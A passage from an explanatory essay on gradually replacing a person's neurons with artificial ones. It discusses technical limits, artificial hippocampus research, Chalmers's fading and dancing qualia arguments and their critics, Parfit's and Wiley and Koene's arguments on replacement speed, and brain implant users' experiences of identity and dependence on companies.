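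Replacing 86 billion neurons over ten years means replacing about 270 per second. With about 2,000 synapses per neuron, this comes to more than 500,000 connections per second. Wiley and Koene calculate that finishing in 100 days would mean replacing 10,000 neurons per second, and finishing in one day would mean replacing a million per second. No surgeon could do this by hand, so the work would need vast numbers of microscopic machines that could navigate to each neuron on their own.

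Heat is another problem. In 2019, Alain Nogaret of the University of Bath and his colleagues built chips that closely reproduced the electrical responses of individual rat neurons. Each used 140 billionths of a watt, so replacing all 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take about 12 kilowatts, 600 times the roughly 20 watts that a brain uses. Computers outside the skull could do most of the computing, as in Moravec's story, but they would need a fast connection to every part they replaced.

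Gradual replacement has one technical advantage over scanning a dead brain, because each device could observe its neuron before taking over. But in a month, a device would observe a neuron that fires once per second only about 2.6 million times, and only in response to what happens that month. The device might learn to predict the neuron's ordinary behaviour without learning how the neuron would change if the patient took up a new language.

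Mistakes might also be hard to notice. The remaining neurons would adapt to the artificial ones, which would help the patient keep functioning but could hide a slow loss of memories she rarely thought about.

### The nearest real work

Turner and Schneider mention Theodore Berger's laboratory at the University of Southern California, which is developing an artificial hippocampus for people with severe memory problems. In a healthy hippocampus, signals pass from a region called CA3 to one called CA1. Berger and his colleagues recorded both regions while people memorised images, and built a model that predicts CA1's spikes from CA3's. A computer could then stimulate CA1 with the predicted pattern. In 2018, Robert Hampson, Berger and their colleagues reported that this improved memory by about 35% in people with epilepsy who already had electrodes in their brains.

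This is probably the closest anyone has come to making an artificial part do the work of human brain tissue in memory. But each patient's hippocampus was still working, and the electrodes reached only a tiny fraction of its neurons. The experiment shows that a device can help the hippocampus, but not whether one could replace it.

The biologist Jean Hébert wants to repair damage and reverse ageing in the brain by replacing its outer layer with young living tissue, a small piece at a time. The result would be a younger brain rather than a machine. In 2024 he joined ARPA-H, a US government agency that funds ambitious medical research, to lead work on this. His plan relies on plasticity, the brain's ability to reorganise itself. When a tumour grows slowly, the brain can sometimes move language to a different area before the tumour destroys the original one. New tissue would arrive without any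 memories, so it would have to take on functions from the surrounding tissue before surgeons replaced the next piece. Abilities can evidently move, but nobody knows how many of a person's memories would.

In September 2026, researchers led by Stanford University announced that they had created mice with a cortex grown from human-derived cells. *Scientists Created Mice With Half-Human Brains* (Hashemi, 2026) says they developed the animals to study brain diseases. *Hybrid human-mouse brain created in landmark lab experiment* (McRae, 2026) says the experiment greatly improved the integration of human brain tissue with another animal's nervous system. This is encouraging evidence that a brain can accept a large amount of new tissue. But the researchers put the tissue into partially formed brains, so the mice had no adult memories or habits to lose.

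### Would experience fade?

Even if each artificial neuron worked perfectly, Ana's experiences might fade as her own neurons disappeared. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, argues that they would not. (Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks.) His first argument assumes the opposite and tries to show that this leads somewhere implausible:

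1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a person, with parts that affect one another exactly as the person's neurons do, has no experiences. Call it Robot.
2. Imagine a series of cases between the person and Robot, each with one more neuron replaced. All of them behave in the same way.
3. Somewhere in the series, experience must disappear, either suddenly or gradually.
4. If it disappears suddenly, replacing a single neuron can switch off a rich field of experience. No known law of nature has a jump like that.
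5. If it fades, someone in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe, sees a dull pink but sincerely says that he sees bright red. Joe is rational and his brain is functioning normally, yet he is wrong about nearly everything he experiences.
6. Both outcomes are very implausible, so Robot probably has experiences after all.

Searle imagined a more frightening outcome, in which the patient realises that she is going blind but hears her own voice calmly describing a red object. Chalmers replies that her panic would have to correspond to something in her brain, but her remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done anyway, so nothing could produce it.

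The weakest step is the claim that Joe couldn't be so wrong. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) reports the philosopher Ned Block's objection that Joe isn't healthy, because his ability to observe his own experiences has completely failed. Calling Joe healthy just because his parts work normally assumes what Chalmers is trying to prove. Critics can also point out that the same process produces Joe's reports and Robot's, so someone who doesn't trust Robot when it says it sees bright red has no obvious reason to trust Joe.

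Mogensen offers a different response to Chalmers. If a man loses his hair one strand at a time, there may be a period when it is neither true nor false that he is bald. Joe could be a similar borderline case. If a vivid experience is a pattern of activity across a whole living brain, then replacing neurons with chips preserves the pattern but makes it less clear that it counts as brain activity. It would be neither true nor false that Joe sees bright red, and he would definitely not be seeing dull pink. Experience would then disappear without either of the outcomes Chalmers finds implausible, a sudden jump or a period of faded experience. But we would have to accept that there might be no fact about whether Joe is conscious at all.

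In his second argument, Chalmers imagines that surgeons install a silicon version of one of his brain circuits next to the original, with a switch between them. If silicon produced different experiences, flipping the switch could make an apple look blue instead of red. Flipping it repeatedly would make the colours "dance", but he would never notice, because everything he thought and said would continue as before. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, doesn't find this absurd, because it is no surprise that introspection misses the difference if the rest of the brain receives exactly the same signals from either circuit. Chalmers originally thought this was the stronger of his two arguments, but Mogensen notes that Chalmers now prefers the first.

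Both arguments assume that chips could do everything neurons do that matters to how the brain works. Mogensen mentions the possibility that only living cells can do this. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness* (2026) responds to similar objections by arguing that critics should specify what a simulation leaves out, so that its designers can include it.

Schneider suggests a practical test in which doctors replace tissue that supports consciousness with chips. If patients notice no loss, that is evidence that the chips can support consciousness too. The test could reveal bad chips, but Chalmers points out that a patient with perfect chips would report no change regardless of what had happened to their experience, because the chips would produce the same words.

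If Tononi's theory is right, gradual replacement might preserve consciousness better than running an emulation on ordinary computers, because the artificial neurons could be physically connected like the originals.

The arguments about qualia leave open who has the experiences. Chalmers keeps the switchable circuit small because switching half the brain might create a new person, who would have no earlier experience to compare with the present one. So even if he is right, he has shown only that someone, possibly not Ana, would go on seeing red.

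### Does the speed matter?

Besides the series that ends in a replica of Greta Garbo, Parfit described a series of cases in which a person's memories and character never change. In each successive case, surgeons replace a larger share of the person's cells with exact duplicates, from none to all. He drew the same conclusion about the middle cases in both series.

Parfit also compared two ways of replacing a whole brain. In one, surgeons replace a hundredth of the brain in each of a hundred operations. In the other, they remove all the old parts before inserting any new ones. The patient ends up with the same brain either way. The only difference is that in the first, new parts work alongside old ones for a while, and he doubted that this could matter so much.

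Wiley and Koene use a similar idea to argue that gradual replacement is no better than scanning and copying:

1. Start with a replacement that takes years, and shorten it to a day, a second and finally an instant. In the instant version, a tiny device sits beside each neuron and learns its behaviour, and then a master switch makes all the devices take over at once.
2. The finished brain is the same at every speed, so it would be strange if the person survived at one speed and died at a slightly faster one.
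3. Even in the instant version, each neuron's job moves to a device 10 to 100 microns away. Now increase the distance until the new brain is across the room.
4. The finished brain is still the same, so it would be strange if the person survived a move of a few microns but not one of a few metres.
5. A brain scanned at the moment of the switch and rebuilt across the room is what scan-and-copy produces. So the person survives both procedures or neither.

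Chalmers had already used the change of speed in his optimistic argument, and Wiley and Koene add the change of distance. They point out that the tiny moves in gradual replacement, at 10 microns for each of 86 billion neurons, add up to 860 kilometres. They think people survive both procedures, but their argument works just as well for someone who thinks people survive neither.

The argument about distance is convincing, since it is hard to see why a few metres should determine whether someone survives. The weaker assumption is that two procedures with the same result must have the same effect on identity. A forged painting could match the original atom for atom and still not be the original, because it has a different history.

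Someone who prefers gradual replacement can also choose a cut-off that isn't arbitrary. The faster the replacement, the less time old and new parts work together, and the point where that time reaches zero is a natural place to draw a line. Scanning a dead brain falls beyond that line and adds a period when nothing works at all. If this overlap between old and new parts keeps a person the same, gradual replacement is safer than scanning. But if Parfit is right that the overlap can't matter so much, Ana has little reason to prefer the slower procedure.

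Wiley and Koene also mention that very little matter stays in our bodies for long. That is good evidence that we can survive having our matter replaced slowly, but weaker evidence that we could survive having living cells replaced with chips, because a living body replaces its matter by itself and with more of the same kind.

### What implant users say

Today's implants replace almost none of the brain, but their users can say whether they still feel like themselves. Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with severe epilepsy, received an experimental implant in 2010. Electrodes on her brain detected activity that often came before a seizure, and lights on a handheld unit warned her in time to take medication. She told the ethicist Frederic Gilbert that she and the device had become one. It gave her the confidence to do things she had avoided. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she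 had to have it removed, although she and her husband had tried to buy it. She grieved for it and felt that she had lost part of herself.

Her implant only read signals from her brain and gave warnings, without sending anything back in. It carried far less information than Neuralink's does, so a device evidently doesn't need a fast connection to become part of how someone sees themselves. Much like Otto's notebook, the implant was always there and she trusted it.

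Other people have reacted differently. Gilbert and his colleagues interviewed six people from the same trial. Some felt more in control of their lives, but the implant could also cause severe distress and a feeling of having lost control. In a 2006 French study, 19 of 29 people with Parkinson's disease felt unfamiliar to themselves after doctors implanted electrodes that stimulate the brain. The stimulation may not have been the only cause, because the patients were also adjusting to a sudden recovery after years of illness.

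In a Dutch case reported in 2004, stimulation allowed a man with Parkinson's disease to move but also made him manic. With the stimulator off, he was calm but confined to bed. His doctors asked him to choose while it was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital. They could consult him in both states because the stimulator could be switched on and off. If someone's character changed over ten years of gradual replacement, there would be no way to bring the earlier person back and ask them.

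### A mind that depends on a company

Leggett lost her implant because a business failed. More than 350 people with artificial retinas made by Second Sight lost the company's support around 2020, when it nearly went out of business. Some of their implants later failed, and the users had great difficulty getting them repaired.

The consequences would be much worse if a company's hardware held someone's memories. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with a person's surroundings can sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. If that applies to Otto's notebook, it would apply even more to an artificial hippocampus, and a company that cancelled the service might cause a brain injury. Turner and Schneider mention stories in which companies or governments hack people's thoughts or cut off their implants. Schneider also worries about privacy, since companies already collect a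 lot of data from people's phones.

An emulated person would be in an even weaker position than someone with an implant, who at least has physical possession of the device. Torres (2026), in *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun*, asks who will own the computers that digital minds run on, and expects rich people to keep the benefits for themselves. Laws could require companies to provide spare parts, publish their designs or set aside money for long-term support, but someone would still have to maintain the hardware for the rest of the person's life.

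### Comparing the two routes

Merger can mean adding a device or replacing the brain, and the risks to identity are quite different.

| | Scanned copy | Merger: added device | Merger: gradual replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap | Possibly decades without a working brain | None | None, if new parts take over while the brain works |
| Duplication | Easy, because the person is a file | Only the device's contents | Increasingly easy as more parts become artificial |
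| Reversibility | None with current methods, which destroy the brain | Often possible, but can be traumatic | Can stop partway, but cannot bring back lost neurons |
| Drift of character | Errors arrive all at once | Gradual | Gradual, and the brain's own adaptation may hide it |
| Control of the artificial part | Whoever runs the computer controls the whole mind | The maker may control the device | The maker may control more and more of the mind |

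Gradual replacement only postpones the problem of duplication. The chips have to store the strengths of their synapses as data, and if technicians can read that data, they can copy it. Once the replacement is complete, they could make a second Ana as easily as from a scan. Wiley and Koene add that some versions of the procedure could leave the original brain unharmed, so there would be two Anas straight away.

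The main practical advantage of merging is that Ana could stop if something went wrong. But as her character changed, her opinion of the changes might shift too. She would be wise to decide in advance how much change to accept, and to ask people who know her well to tell her when she reached that limit.
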